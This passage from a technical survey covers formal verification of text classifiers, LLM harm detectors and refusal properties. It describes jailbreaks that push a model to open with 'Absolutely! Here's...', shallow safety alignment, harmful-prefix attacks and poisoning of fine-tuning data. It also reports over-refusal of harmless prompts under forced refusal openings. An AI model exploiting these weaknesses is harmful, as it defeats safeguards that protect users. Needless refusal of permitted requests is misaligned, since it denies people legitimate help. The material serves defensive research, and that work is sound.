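Casadio and colleagues compare ordinary training with training on data with added rewordings, and with the adversarial training described above, done either inside cubes with ε = 0.05 or inside paraphrase boxes. The table shows Marabou's verifiability figures. In each row, the added rewordings and the paraphrase boxes used in training are the same kind as the boxes being verified.

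| Boxes to verify | Ordinary | Added rewordings | Adversarial, cubes | Adversarial, paraphrase boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, character changes | 4.9% | 8.5% | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Robot, word changes | 11.7% | 11.3% | 41.9% | 45.1% |
| Medical, character changes | 64.0% | 37.1% | 79.3% | 77.6% |
| Medical, rewritten sentences | 61.6% | 38.2% | 66.2% | 82.2% |

Adversarial training matters most. Casadio and colleagues say that adding rewordings lowers verifiability, which is true of the medical questions but not always of the robot ones. They also say that knowledge of the paraphrase boxes plays the key role. The last row supports this, as training on those boxes gains 16 points over training on cubes. In the second row the gain is only about 3 points out of a total rise of 33, and in the third row cubes do slightly better. In ERAN's results for the medical questions, training on cubes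 does better for every kind of box.

Test accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.6% to 92.4% on the robot questions with training on word-change boxes, and from 94.5% to 93.5% on the medical questions with training on rewritten sentences.

### Proving the wrong label

A high verifiability score doesn't mean that the classifier is good. All the regions are for sentences the filter should recognise, so a classifier that recognised every sentence would satisfy the property in all of them. In later experiments with more varied rewordings, training moved some classifiers towards recognising everything. With the 22-million-parameter encoder, adversarial training raised the share of robot questions the classifier caught from 91.3% to 98.6%, but the share of its detections that were correct fell from 95.7% to 85.0%. With an encoder of 2.7 billion parameters, the classifier caught 99.8% of robot questions,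 but only 60.2% of its detections were correct. Because the dataset is balanced, about 50% of detections would be correct if a classifier recognised every sentence.

Casadio and colleagues accept false alarms because a chatbot breaks no law by saying it is an AI when it doesn't have to. But a filter with many false alarms can make a chatbot annoying to use.

A second kind of mistake comes from the region itself. Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about the chatbot's identity. If the encoder places the new sentence in the box, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error, which can arise when a rewording changes the meaning or when the encoder puts two unrelated sentences close together.

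For a set of regions S₁, …, S_l and a set V of vectors from sentences with a different label, they define

embedding error = (number of regions Sᵢ that contain at least one vector in V) / l.

If 3 of 100 regions contain such a sentence, the embedding error is 3%. A region counts once whether it contains one such sentence or a hundred, and the result depends on which sentences the researchers put in V. An embedding error of zero means that none of those sentences fell in a region, but sentences outside V still could.

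### safeNLP and the verification competition

One aim of *ANTONIO* was to get language problems into the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The competition now includes safeNLP, a benchmark from this work that uses small classifiers on sentence embeddings like the one described above. The competition's query format, covered in the section on single decisions, can directly express a box and a condition on two scores.

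*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that CORA entered only nine of the 25 benchmarks and nnenum only twelve, but both entered safeNLP. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues list safeNLP among the 14 benchmarks entered by ACT, a newer tool. The verifier α,β-CROWN entered every benchmark and won overall in both years, but the overall rankings combine all the benchmarks, so they don't show how well it did on safeNLP. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points whatever the networks' size, so a set of tiny text classifiers can count for as much as a set of large image networks.

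Casadio and colleagues found large differences between verifiers on their own medical classifier. With the same trained network and the same boxes around rewritten sentences, α,β-CROWN verified 88.4%, Marabou 82.2%, ERAN 57.4% and CORA 29.1%. With zonotopes instead of boxes, CORA verified 55.7%. These results contradict their statement elsewhere in the paper that Marabou proves more than α,β-CROWN. Marabou is complete and should in principle decide every case, so it probably ran out of time on at least some of the boxes that α,β-CROWN verified. The verifier can therefore affect the result as much as the shape of the region does, and verifiability figures from different tools are not comparable.

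### A paraphrase region inside a transformer

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) puts a paraphrase region at the start of a transformer, where the fixed-encoder approach does no verification. It builds a polytope (a shape with flat sides) around each of three sets of five paraphrases in embedding space, then propagates each polytope through the first layer of BERT-tiny using constrained polynomial zonotopes.

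Both of the layer's attention heads passed every test over a ball of radius 0.002, but their results differed over the paraphrase regions. Depending on the set of paraphrases, the first head provably kept attending most to the same token at 43–57% of positions, and the second at 0–57%. The most-attended token provably kept at least a fifth of the attention at 71% of positions for the first head and 14–71% for the second. All of these percentages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that each was computed from only seven token positions.

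The experiment shows that a result over a small ball can miss differences that appear once the region includes real rewordings. It certifies two heads in one layer of a very small model but does not certify the model's output, so it doesn't replace the classifier proofs of Casadio and colleagues.

### Estimating instead of proving

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, estimate how often a random rewording changes a model's answer. Their method, RoMA, produces up to 1,000 versions of a sentence by replacing randomly chosen words with neighbours in a set of word vectors. It records the model's confidence in its second-choice label for each version, fits a normal distribution to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates the probability that the label changes. RoMA needs no access to the model's weights, so it works on large models. On networks small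 enough for an exact count, Levy and colleagues report an error of at most 1%. On a set of aircraft-control networks, RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method had not finished after 24 hours. The result is an estimate that depends on the fitted distribution, not a proof or a bound with a stated confidence. It also describes only random changes, so an attacker who searches for a rare bad rewording can succeed against a model with an excellent score. The word vectors also have the problem that La Malfa and Kwiatkowska raised, since "bad" may count as a close neighbour of "good".

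## Which regions contain real texts that mean the same

A proof over a region is useful only if the region matches the texts that people type. A region can leave out texts that matter, so the proof covers less than it appears to. It can also include texts whose right answer differs from the original's, and a successful proof then guarantees a mistake on each of them. Nonsensical texts in the region do less harm because they have no right answer, though they can still make a proof fail.

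The right answer has to stay the same across the region, which is slightly different from the meaning staying the same. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right label. Many edits also change a text's meaning but not its topic, so the right label for a topic classifier stays the same.

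### One question under each kind of region

A filter might, for example, have to recognise the question "How long should I wait before I drink after surgery" as medical. The question has ten words, and for simplicity each word counts as one token. Two other questions help compare the regions. "When can I have wine again following my operation" asks nearly the same thing in other words. "How long should I wait before I drink after work" differs by one word and isn't medical.

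| Region | Texts in the region | Contains the "operation" question? | Contains the "after work" question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five synonyms for each word | 6¹⁰, about 60 million | no | only if the list is faulty |
| Any two token changes, 30,522-token vocabulary | about 42 billion | no | yes |
| Ball of radius 0.001 in BERT-tiny | 1 | no | no |
| Paraphrase box | the collected rewordings and an unknown remainder | yes if someone collected it, otherwise unknown | unknown |

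The 42 billion texts come from 45 pairs of positions with 30,521 possible replacements at each position. Most of these texts are nonsense, because the vocabulary is full of word fragments, symbols and unrelated words.

The regions defined by the word list and the edit budget barely overlap. Of the 60 million texts the word list allows, only 1 + 50 + 1,125 = 1,176 differ from the original in at most two words, as the edit budget requires. A certificate over either region therefore covers almost none of the other. Neither region contains the "operation" question, because it has nine words.

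### Whether listed words keep the meaning

Most of the evidence on word substitutions comes from studies of attacks. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced *TextFooler*, an attack that replaces words with near neighbours in vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart. Jia and colleagues used the same kind of vectors for their lists. Human judges gave the original and altered texts the same label in 92% of cases for film-review sentences and 85% for sentence pairs, and rated their similarity at 0.91 and 0.86 out of 1 on average.

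Morris and colleagues thought the similarity question was too easy, because people may call two passages similar when only a few words differ, even if those words matter. They instead asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, and required an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler scored 3.28 and the older GeneticAttack scored 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". When they tightened the similarity thresholds and added a grammar check, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Some real failures remained, such as a review that BERT relabelled from negative to positive when "film" became "films".

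A word that fits a sentence well can still change its meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had crowd workers rate, from 1 to 7, whether single-word swaps from four attacks kept the meaning. TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its swaps shown in context scored above 5, "somewhat agree". The figure was 3% for an attack that took its candidates from BERT's guesses. Its only check was sentence similarity, which it applied more strictly than the other attacks did.

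An attack usually changes several words, so they multiplied the probabilities that each swap is valid. If 24% of single swaps are valid and the swaps are independent, about 6% of two-word attacks and 1.4% of three-word attacks contain only valid swaps. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed, they estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. They argue that, although swaps in one sentence aren't independent, assuming independence overestimates the share of valid attacks, since readers are less likely to accept a sentence as the changes accumulate.

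These figures can't be applied directly to the certified lists. An attack searches for swaps that break the classifier, and bad synonyms break it more often than good ones. TextFooler also considers 50 neighbours per word, while Jia and colleagues used eight and then filtered them. The raters also judged meaning, whereas the certificate needs only the label to stay the same. *Double Perturbation* (2021) tested labels by asking annotators for the sentiment of 100 texts before and after a synonym swap. The sentiment stayed the same for 85% of ordinary test examples and 71% of the altered examples on which a swap fooled the model. Some of the changes in the ordinary examples may come from annotators disagreeing about ambiguous reviews rather than from bad synonyms.

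Even a good list of substitutes produces many bad texts, because a certificate covers every combination. If 90% of the listed substitutes for the medical question were acceptable, 58% of the 60 million texts would contain at least one bad swap. At 99%, the share would be 8%, or nearly five million texts. The original label would still be correct for many of them, since a clumsy question about surgery is still about surgery. In a film review, though, a bad swap may change the word that expresses the opinion, which could make the label wrong.

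Filtering a word list by the similarity of word vectors can raise the share of valid swaps, since Hauser and colleagues found that a swap is more likely to be valid when the two words' vectors are more similar. On Yelp reviews, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 (1 means that two vectors point the same way) cut the success rate of one attack from 93% to 50% and of another from 92% to 33%. Morris and colleagues proposed stricter thresholds of 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences, but Hauser and colleagues objected that these reject many swaps that people accept.

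Word senses are a harder problem for a fixed list. "Surgery" can mean an operation or, in Britain, a doctor's office, so a dictionary may offer a substitute for the wrong sense. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) identifies this as a fault of methods that draw on WordNet, a large dictionary of synonym sets. In the ratings by Hauser and colleagues, WordNet swaps averaged 3.83 without context and 2.70 with it. Building the list separately for each sentence could remove most such errors, and the language-model filter of Jia and colleagues partly does this. No list of single-word substitutes can add the "operation" question, because swapping words one for one never changes the number of words.

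### How many edits a request can survive

An edit budget has a limit that comes from the text itself. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* calls it the Human Bound. Let K again be the smallest number of tokens whose removal takes away a request's harmful meaning. Some text at distance K is then harmless, so the largest radius within which every text is still harmful is at most

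K − 1.

If a request stays harmful until two words are both removed, say an action and its target, K is 2 and no valid radius can exceed 1. The paper's example allows too large a radius, because the request it describes needs both words to express its intent, so removing either one is enough. K would then be 1 and the valid radius 0. The same is true of the medical question, since replacing "surgery" makes it non-medical.

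The researchers estimated K by hand for their 50 harmful prompts. These estimates give an average bound of 2.12 tokens, just above the 2.02 they certified for GPT-4o. For character changes, the bound is 4.04 and the certified average is 3.84.

The comparison gives limited reassurance because the bound applies to an ideal judge of harmfulness, and to a detector only if it agrees with that judge throughout the region. A detector that still flags a prompt after the harmful words have been removed can have a certified radius above K − 1, but the extra radius comes from false alarms. A detector with a threshold as low as 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ could easily behave this way. Comparing two averages also can't show whether individual certificates exceed the bound, and the researchers annotated the values of K themselves.

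For the requests repeated five times, the average bound is 14.60 tokens, more than twice the certified 6.84. The researchers attribute most of this gap to noise that alters every token with the same probability, however important the token is. Noise that leaves important words unchanged might close some of the gap, but nobody has yet worked out how to derive tight certificates for it.

Certifying a safety filter over an edit budget is reasonable even if some of the edits change the prompt's meaning. The filter only has to keep flagging a harmful prompt, so if an attacker edits the harm out, the attacker gains nothing and the filter's mistake is a false alarm. This reasoning fails for film reviews, where changing "good" to "bad" reverses the correct label and a classifier that keeps its original label is wrong.

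A guarantee can also require false alarms. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* gives the example of appending "answer by refusing and explaining why this is dangerous" to a harmful request, which arguably makes it harmless. A filter guaranteed to block the original request with any suffix of that length has to block the new prompt too.

Improving the verifier or the model cannot raise the Human Bound, because K depends on the request. The researchers conclude that the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how far apart two meanings are, and that verification may need a measure that tracks meaning more closely.

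### How far a ball must reach

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* certifies balls in BERT-tiny's embedding space with radii of 0.001 to 0.002, which are far too small to contain any other token. A typical token's nearest neighbour is 0.106 away, 50 to 100 times the certified radius. This distance is at most 0.072 for a tenth of the tokens and more than 0.134 for another tenth.

The paper replies that the ball is meant for attacks on the vectors themselves. That is fair, but it means the paper can't claim anything about how the model handles rewordings.

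In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) aimed to cover word substitutions with balls. Instead of fixing the radius ε, they sought each text's maximal safe radius, the largest ε for which every point in the ball gets the same label as the text. This is the distance from the text to the classifier's decision boundary.

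The maximal safe radius is NP-hard to compute exactly, but it can be bounded from both sides. Linear bounds on the network give a radius within which the label provably can't change. A search through the 1,000 or 10,000 nearest replacements for each word, filtered by part of speech, gives an upper bound, because any replacement that changes the label must be at least as far away as the maximal safe radius. In one illustration, swapping "strange" for "odd" falls within the proven radius. "Timeless" falls between the two bounds, so the method can't determine whether it is safe.

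They divided each proven radius by the diameter of the embedding space, which is the greatest distance any substitution can cover. If this ratio exceeds 1 for a word, no replacement for that word can change the label, whether it is a synonym, an antonym or nonsense. They found such words in some film reviews, using a small convolutional network and embeddings of only ten numbers per word. In these cases the ball contains every text made by replacing that one word, including real texts.

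This depends on the embeddings having very few numbers per word. On film-review sentences, with embeddings trained alongside the classifier, the average proven radius for a single word fell from 0.278 of the diameter with five numbers per word to 0.004 with 50 and 0.002 with 100. Those embeddings mostly record whether a word is positive or negative, so they are easy to certify but represent little else. With 50-number GloVe vectors, a widely used set learned from which words occur together, the average lower bound was 0.007 and the average upper bound 0.646, so the true radius could be anywhere in a ninety-fold range. The upper figure is inflated because La Malfa and colleagues recorded the full diameter whenever the search found nothing.

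The maximal safe radius measures the distance to the nearest change of label, whether or not that change is a mistake. One successful substitution turned "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre" into "it's not gratifying just decently mediocre", and the label went from negative to positive. Another replaced "many" with "worst" in a positive review. A classifier that ignored the second change would have a larger safe radius but would be worse at classifying reviews. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether phrases are similar requires context, which their method leaves out.

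Tighter bounds would allow balls with larger radii, and rearranging the embeddings can bring synonyms closer together. GloVe places "good" near "bad" because they occur in the same phrases. Correcting the vectors for synonyms and antonyms raised the proven radius by up to a factor of two for small embeddings, but by less for large ones. The radius is still the same for every word, though. In BERT-tiny, a radius of 0.106 would add at least one other token for about half the vocabulary and none for the other half, and the added token need not be a synonym. Letting the radius vary by word and by direction would fix this, but would require deciding which words belong inside, which is the task the ball was meant to avoid.

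### The unlisted part of a paraphrase region

Of the regions compared, only paraphrase regions can contain the "operation" question without also containing billions of unrelated texts. They do so by covering far more space than a ball. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, regions built from five paraphrases each were up to 3,500 times as wide as the paper's ball.

Some of that width comes from how the shape is built. The method averages the five paraphrases, then adds each paraphrase's difference from the average, multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. Setting one factor to 1 and the others to 0 gives a paraphrase, but changing the 1 to −1 gives that paraphrase's mirror image across the average, which may not correspond to any sentence. For example, if two paraphrases had the one-number embeddings 1 and 3, their average would be 2 and the differences −1 and 1, so the region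 would run from 0 to 4, twice the width of the interval between the paraphrases. The five paraphrases must also have the same number of tokens, which excludes many natural rewordings, including the "operation" question.

Casadio and colleagues recommend reporting generalisability and embedding error alongside every proof. They also propose checking the rewordings before drawing the box. The checks use human judges, the cosine similarity of sentence vectors, and ROUGE-N, a score for how many word sequences two texts share.

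These checks can remove bad rewordings, and a better encoder can move unrelated sentences further apart. Neither can show that the region contains every valid rewording, because the measured share of new rewordings that fall inside it depends on which ones the testers thought to generate. Testers also can't read through the region's contents as they would a word list, because the encoder can't turn points in the region back into sentences. If they find the "after work" question inside a medical box, they can shrink the box and verify it again, but if they find no such sentence, they have learned only about the sentences they tried.

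## Properties about a single decision

A query needs an output property as well as an input region. The property is easiest to write when the model must choose from a fixed list of answers, such as "medical" and "not medical", because each choice is either the wanted one or not. A response of several hundred words can go wrong in many more ways.

### Comparing scores

If s_j(x) is the score that a classifier gives label j, and y is the right label, the property is a set of linear inequalities:

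s_y(x) − s_j(x) > 0 for every other label j and every x in X.

The smallest of these differences is the margin.

The annual competition for verifiers uses a specification language called VNN-LIB. In version 1.0, the inputs are X0, X1, and so on, and the outputs are Y0, Y1, and so on. Ladner and colleagues explain that a specification describes a counterexample, not the property itself. For a filter with two labels, such as those in safeNLP, the file contains a range for each input and the line `(assert (<= Y0 Y1))`. If the first label is right, this line describes a point where the wrong label scores at least as high. With more than two labels, the file contains one such comparison per wrong label, joined by "or".

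*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that version 1.0 can refer to only one network. To verify properties the language cannot express, researchers have had to build part of the property into the network. One benchmark in the 2026 competition copies the network's inputs to its outputs so that a condition can compare them. Another computes sines and cosines in extra layers because the language lacks them. Adding softmax to the network in the same way would turn a condition on a probability into a comparison with a constant.

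### Two runs of one network

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give the VNN-LIB language a formal grammar and an exact meaning, which they checked with a proof assistant. Users must now state the type of number the network uses. A user who wants the verifier to treat rounded numbers as real numbers must declare this, accepting that the result may be unsound for the network as it runs. A query can also place conditions on a network's intermediate values.

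The addition that matters most for text is that a query can declare several networks and mark one as equal to another. This allows the property that two similar inputs get the same answer, whichever answer that is. For two labels, a counterexample is a pair of inputs a and c with

|aᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, s₀(a) − s₁(a) ≥ m, and s₁(c) ≥ s₀(c).

The network gives input a the first label with a lead of at least m but does not give input c that label by a clear lead. A second query with the labels swapped covers the other case. The lead m is necessary because points on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close when a connected region contains both labels. With m = 0, every classifier that uses both labels in such a region would fail.

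The property doesn't require knowing the right label for each text, so it could cover unlabelled questions. But the query still needs a formula that defines which pairs are rewordings of each other, and closeness in embedding space is a poor one, as the earlier sections showed.

Every benchmark in the 2026 competition's main track came in both versions. Four in the second track came only in version 2.0. One of these four tests monotonicity (whether raising an input ever lowers an output) in small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which also requires comparing two runs. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools handled most version 2.0 files and switched to version 1.0 when a file contained a construct they didn't support. The organizers aim to use only version 2.0 next year.

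VNN-LIB is unsuitable for generated text, even with repeated runs of the model. To feed the model its own output, a query would have to list every possible token and its embedding, which for GPT-2 means 50,257 alternatives at each step. VNN-LIB also can't express random choice, because a query only tests whether a suitable input exists.

### Labels and harm detectors

For a text classifier, the label is the whole output, so a proof about the margin covers everything the user receives. This is no longer true if a chatbot uses the label to decide how to respond.

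A detector placed in front of a chatbot has a score D(x) and a threshold τ, and the property for a region of harmful prompts is

D(x) > τ for every x in X.

If the system returns a fixed refusal whenever the detector flags a prompt, this property determines the full response, because the user never sees text from the chatbot. However, the property covers only harmful prompts in the region. The chatbot can still give a harmful answer to a prompt that the detector correctly let through.

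Some detectors are language models that reply in free text. Kumar and colleagues ask Llama 2 whether a prompt is harmful, then search its reply for phrases such as "Not harmful". If no such phrase appears, they flag the prompt, so a garbled reply can cause a false alarm but not a missed attack. Because the replies are random, their guarantee for erase-and-check is probabilistic. The procedure flags an attacked prompt at least as often as the filter flags the original, so prompts that the filter misses have no protection. They estimated the 92% figure for Llama 2 from 60,000 samples, with an error below one percentage point at 99.9% confidence.

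Verifying a smoothed detector requires the same kind of bound on its averaged score. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* proves such a bound for changes of about two tokens.

The detectors of Kezins and colleagues end in a sigmoid, an increasing function that turns a number into a score between 0 and 1. For their last-layer boxes, the property is therefore equivalent to the linear condition

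w · x + b > ln(τ / (1 − τ)),

where w and b are the weights and offset of the last layer. They trained three detectors for toxic text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and found a counterexample in every configuration of boxes. Lowering the threshold until the detector caught every harmful prompt in the evaluation set did not change this result.

They conclude that the detectors have safety holes, but the result may only show that the boxes are too large. The lowest score in a box is at a corner where every coordinate has its worst value at once. A last-layer vector has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so it's possible that no prompt produces a vector close to that corner. The boxes also leave out harmful prompts, since the single box for Llama contained only 23% of new ones. One could write a version 2.0 query to check whether any input reaches the corner, but answering it would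 require verifying the whole transformer.

Kezins and colleagues also fit Gaussian distributions to the harmful vectors and calculate how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, they report that this share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures describe the fitted distributions, which may differ from the prompts users write.

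### The most likely next token

The property that token t stays the most likely next token is

s_t(x) − s_j(x) > 0 for every other token j,

or 50,256 inequalities for GPT-2. By the partly estimated figures in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, it held for 92% of texts at the smallest radius.

The consequence for the full response depends on how the system picks tokens. If it always takes the most likely one, every input in the region gets the same first token, and a verifier can then check the same property for the second token. A hundred tokens would take a hundred proofs on increasingly long texts, and one failure would stop the process. If 92% of texts passed each step independently, only about 0.02% would pass all hundred. Some texts are probably easier to verify at every step, which would raise that share, but longer texts also loosen the bounds, which would lower it.

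If the system samples its tokens, being the most likely token guarantees very little. At a temperature of 1, a token that leads every other by at least m has a probability of at least

1 / (1 + 50,256 e^(−m)).

A lead of 1 guarantees only 0.005%. Guaranteeing 99% this way requires a lead of about 15.4.

### The first word of a refusal

A chatbot that refuses a harmful request often starts with "Sorry" or "I cannot", and one that complies often starts with "Sure". A property can therefore limit the probability of a compliant opening. If C is a list of such tokens, the property is

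(sum over c in C of P(c | x)) ≤ δ for every x in X.

For one prompt, a single run of the model gives this sum exactly. For a region, a verifier has to bound it.

Attackers have good reason to target the opening of a response. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack that asks the model to begin with "Absolutely! Here's...". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training changes a model's probabilities much more for the first few tokens than for later ones. Even models without safety training gave fewer harmful answers when the researchers started the response with a refusal.

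A single token is often too little to tell a refusal from compliance, because "I" can begin both "I cannot help" and "I can help". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) therefore uses a list S of longer openings, such as "I cannot" and "It is not ethical", and adds up their probabilities:

P_refuse(x) = sum over y in S of P(y | x).

The sum is a true probability only if no opening on the list is the start of another, since otherwise it counts some responses twice. It also misses refusals that begin differently, and it can include compliant responses. For example, "No," is on the list, but it could also begin "No, that isn't difficult, and here is how".

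### What a 99% refusal leaves unproven

Suppose a verifier proves that, for every prompt in a region of harmful requests, the model's first token is a refusal word with probability at least 0.99. Let R be the event that the response starts with a refusal word and H the event that the complete response is harmful. Then

P(H) = P(R) × P(H | R) + P(not R) × P(H | not R).

The certificate bounds only P(R). A response that starts with "Sorry" could continue "for the wait, here are the steps", so the next hundred tokens can be harmful with any probability from 0 to 1. If someone could also show that at most a share h of responses starting with a refusal word are harmful, the total probability of a harmful response would be at most 0.99h + 0.01.

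Tests give a rough estimate of h. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) started Llama-3.1-8B's responses with "I cannot comply with that request because" and let the model continue. Forcing an opening doesn't distort what follows, since the model chooses each token using only the text so far. The table sets h to the share of responses that the judge did not score as correct.

| Harmful prompts from | Judge accuracy with the refusal opening | Resulting limit on harmful responses |
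|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 99.0% | 2.0% |
| HarmBench, standard | 91.6% | 9.3% |
| HarmBench, contextual | 88.7% | 12.2% |
| Sorry-Bench | 74.5% | 26.2% |

The limits in the last column are not certificates, because h comes from a judge's verdicts on test prompts. The forced opening is much more explicit than a single word, so h is probably higher for "Sorry" alone. The same opening raised the refusal rate on one set of harmless prompts from 10.0% to 29.0%. A certificate would also increase such refusals if its region included harmless prompts.

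Checking every continuation is impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ continuations of a hundred tokens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes for this reason that the exact probability of a harmful response is infeasible to compute in general. Certifying each token separately doesn't help much. If each of a hundred tokens had a 99% chance of matching a particular safe text, the whole text would appear with probability 37%. Raising this to 99% would take about 99.99% per token, and would still not count the probability of other safe responses. Later tokens may also be harder to certify. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) placed harmful text at the start of the response and found that attacks succeeded more often as that text got longer.

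The remaining 1% also matters if a user can ask repeatedly. Over a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one response doesn't start with a refusal word could be as high as 63%.

### Certifying tokens against poisoned training data

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify tokens that a model generates, but their region is a set of training sets, not of prompts. For a training set D, it is

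B(D) = { D′ : D′ differs from D by at most k added or removed examples }.

The prompt x stays fixed, and the property must hold for the model trained on each dataset D′ in the region. This covers attacks that add harmful examples to the fine-tuning data.

Their method splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. The models then vote on every token. Adding or removing an example affects only one shard, so k such changes can alter at most k votes. If 12 of 20 models vote for one token and 5 for the runner-up, three changes leave the vote at 9 to 8 at worst. In general, the winner cannot change if its lead is at least 2k + 1.

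Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability, meaning that the token cannot change. It is often stricter than necessary, because advice about cleaning a kitchen may safely begin with "You" or "To" as long as it doesn't tell the reader to mix bleach and ammonia. Their second property, validity, requires only that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful token. Suppose the votes are 9 for "You", 8 for "To", 2 for a harmful token and 1 for another token. Changing one vote can replace "You" with "To", but making the harmful token win takes five changed votes, because it has to overtake both leaders.

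The formula for this number appears to give 7. It seems to count the harmful token's two existing votes as changes the attacker still needs to make. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the validity results are too high wherever some shards already vote for the harmful token.

For longer outputs, they certify one token at a time. As long as all earlier tokens are unchanged, every model votes on the same context, so the smallest certified budget over the first L tokens holds for all of them. The validity test covers only responses that begin with a harmful phrase specified in advance. Ruling out the phrase later in a response requires further tests, and paraphrases aren't covered.

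The table gives results for OLMo-1B, a small open model, after preference training on data split into 20 shards. The outcome of 20 votes can withstand at most nine changes.

| Certified result | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token cannot change | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
| Average number of opening tokens that cannot change | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| First token cannot become the harmful one | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
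| Average number of tokens before the harmful text can be forced | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |

A run-off between the top two tokens raised the stability figure for nine changes from 45.5% to 62.0%, but the average certified opening was still less than one token long.

Larger budgets need more shards. In a second experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software tool calls into 500 shards and treated every other valid call as harmful. Half of the test cases withstood at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data. The voting models chose the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. The certificate guarantees only that poisoning cannot replace one call with another, so it also protects wrong choices. Running all 500 models in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

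These certificates also don't protect against jailbreaks, which change the prompt and leave the training data alone. If a user corrects a typo in the prompt, the votes may change, and the certificate for the original prompt no longer applies.

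## Properties tested on the whole text

The properties in the previous section each concern a single label or token, and even a proof about the first word of a refusal doesn't constrain the words that follow. A verifier can instead test the whole finished response. Because a response is a finite string, any program that reads a string and always returns yes or no, however crude, defines a precise output property by dividing the possible responses into those that pass and those that fail.

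Such a program is an oracle in the sense of Wadhwa and colleagues. Let μ(s) be the probability that the model gives the complete response s, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The probability that a response passes is then

P = (sum of μ(s) over all responses s that pass),

and the output property is P ≥ τ for some threshold τ. The sum has far too many terms to compute, so a verifier reports a lower and an upper bound on it. Wadhwa and colleagues set τ to 0.9. They call a prompt safe if the lower bound is at least 0.9, risky if the upper bound is below 0.9, and open otherwise. A "safe" prompt can therefore still produce a failing response one time in ten.

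### Kinds of oracle

Oracles differ in how early a verifier can tell that an unfinished response will fail.

| Kind of test | Example | When a failure is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern match | the response contains no file-deleting command | as soon as the command appears |
| Grammar | the response is valid JSON, a strict data format | when no continuation could make it valid |
| Static analysis of code | no rule for insecure C code matches | when a rule matches, if later code cannot undo the match |
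| Temporal logic, "always" | the sentiment score never drops below a set level | at the first drop |
| Temporal logic, "eventually" | the response says at some point that it comes from an AI | only at the end |

In formal methods, a *safety property* is a condition that, once violated, stays violated. For example, a robot that must avoid obstacles has failed once it hits one, whatever it does next. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* applies this idea to text by requiring that every continuation of a harmful text also count as harmful. A ban on a word meets this requirement, but a rule that the output must be valid JSON does not, because nearly every valid JSON file begins with a fragment that is invalid on its own.

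Researchers can sometimes redefine an oracle so that a text that fails keeps failing as it gets longer. The toxicity oracle of Wadhwa and colleagues uses Detoxify, a trained classifier whose score could fall as a text gets longer, so they fail a response if any opening part of it scores 0.5 or more. Their code oracle applies 26 text patterns and 38 syntax queries from an existing benchmark, and they assume that a match on unfinished code will remain as the code is extended. No program can decide in general whether code is secure, so any security oracle has to rely on a fixed set of rules like these.

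### Searching the tree of responses

The possible responses form a tree in which each branch adds a token. One run of the model, called a forward pass, gives the probabilities of all the branches at one point. BEAVER, a verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, builds this tree starting with the most probable branches.

For example, a model might have only three tokens, A, B and *end*, and the property might be that a response contains no B. The first forward pass gives A a probability of 0.7, B 0.1 and *end* 0.2. The empty response passes, and every response that starts with B fails. Responses that start with A may or may not contain a B later, so the probability of passing lies between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9.

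The second pass computes the probabilities of what can follow A. Suppose the model gives A 0.2, B 0.05 and *end* 0.75. Multiplying these by 0.7, the probability of the first A, gives 0.14 for AA, 0.035 for AB and 0.525 for the finished response A. The lower bound rises to 0.725 and the upper bound falls to 0.865. The table adds a third pass, assuming that the model gives the same probabilities after AA as after A.

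| Forward passes | New passing response | New failing text | Unresolved | Bounds on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | everything, 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | empty, 0.2 | B, 0.1 | A, 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| 2 | A, 0.525 | AB, 0.035 | AA, 0.14 | 0.725 to 0.865 |
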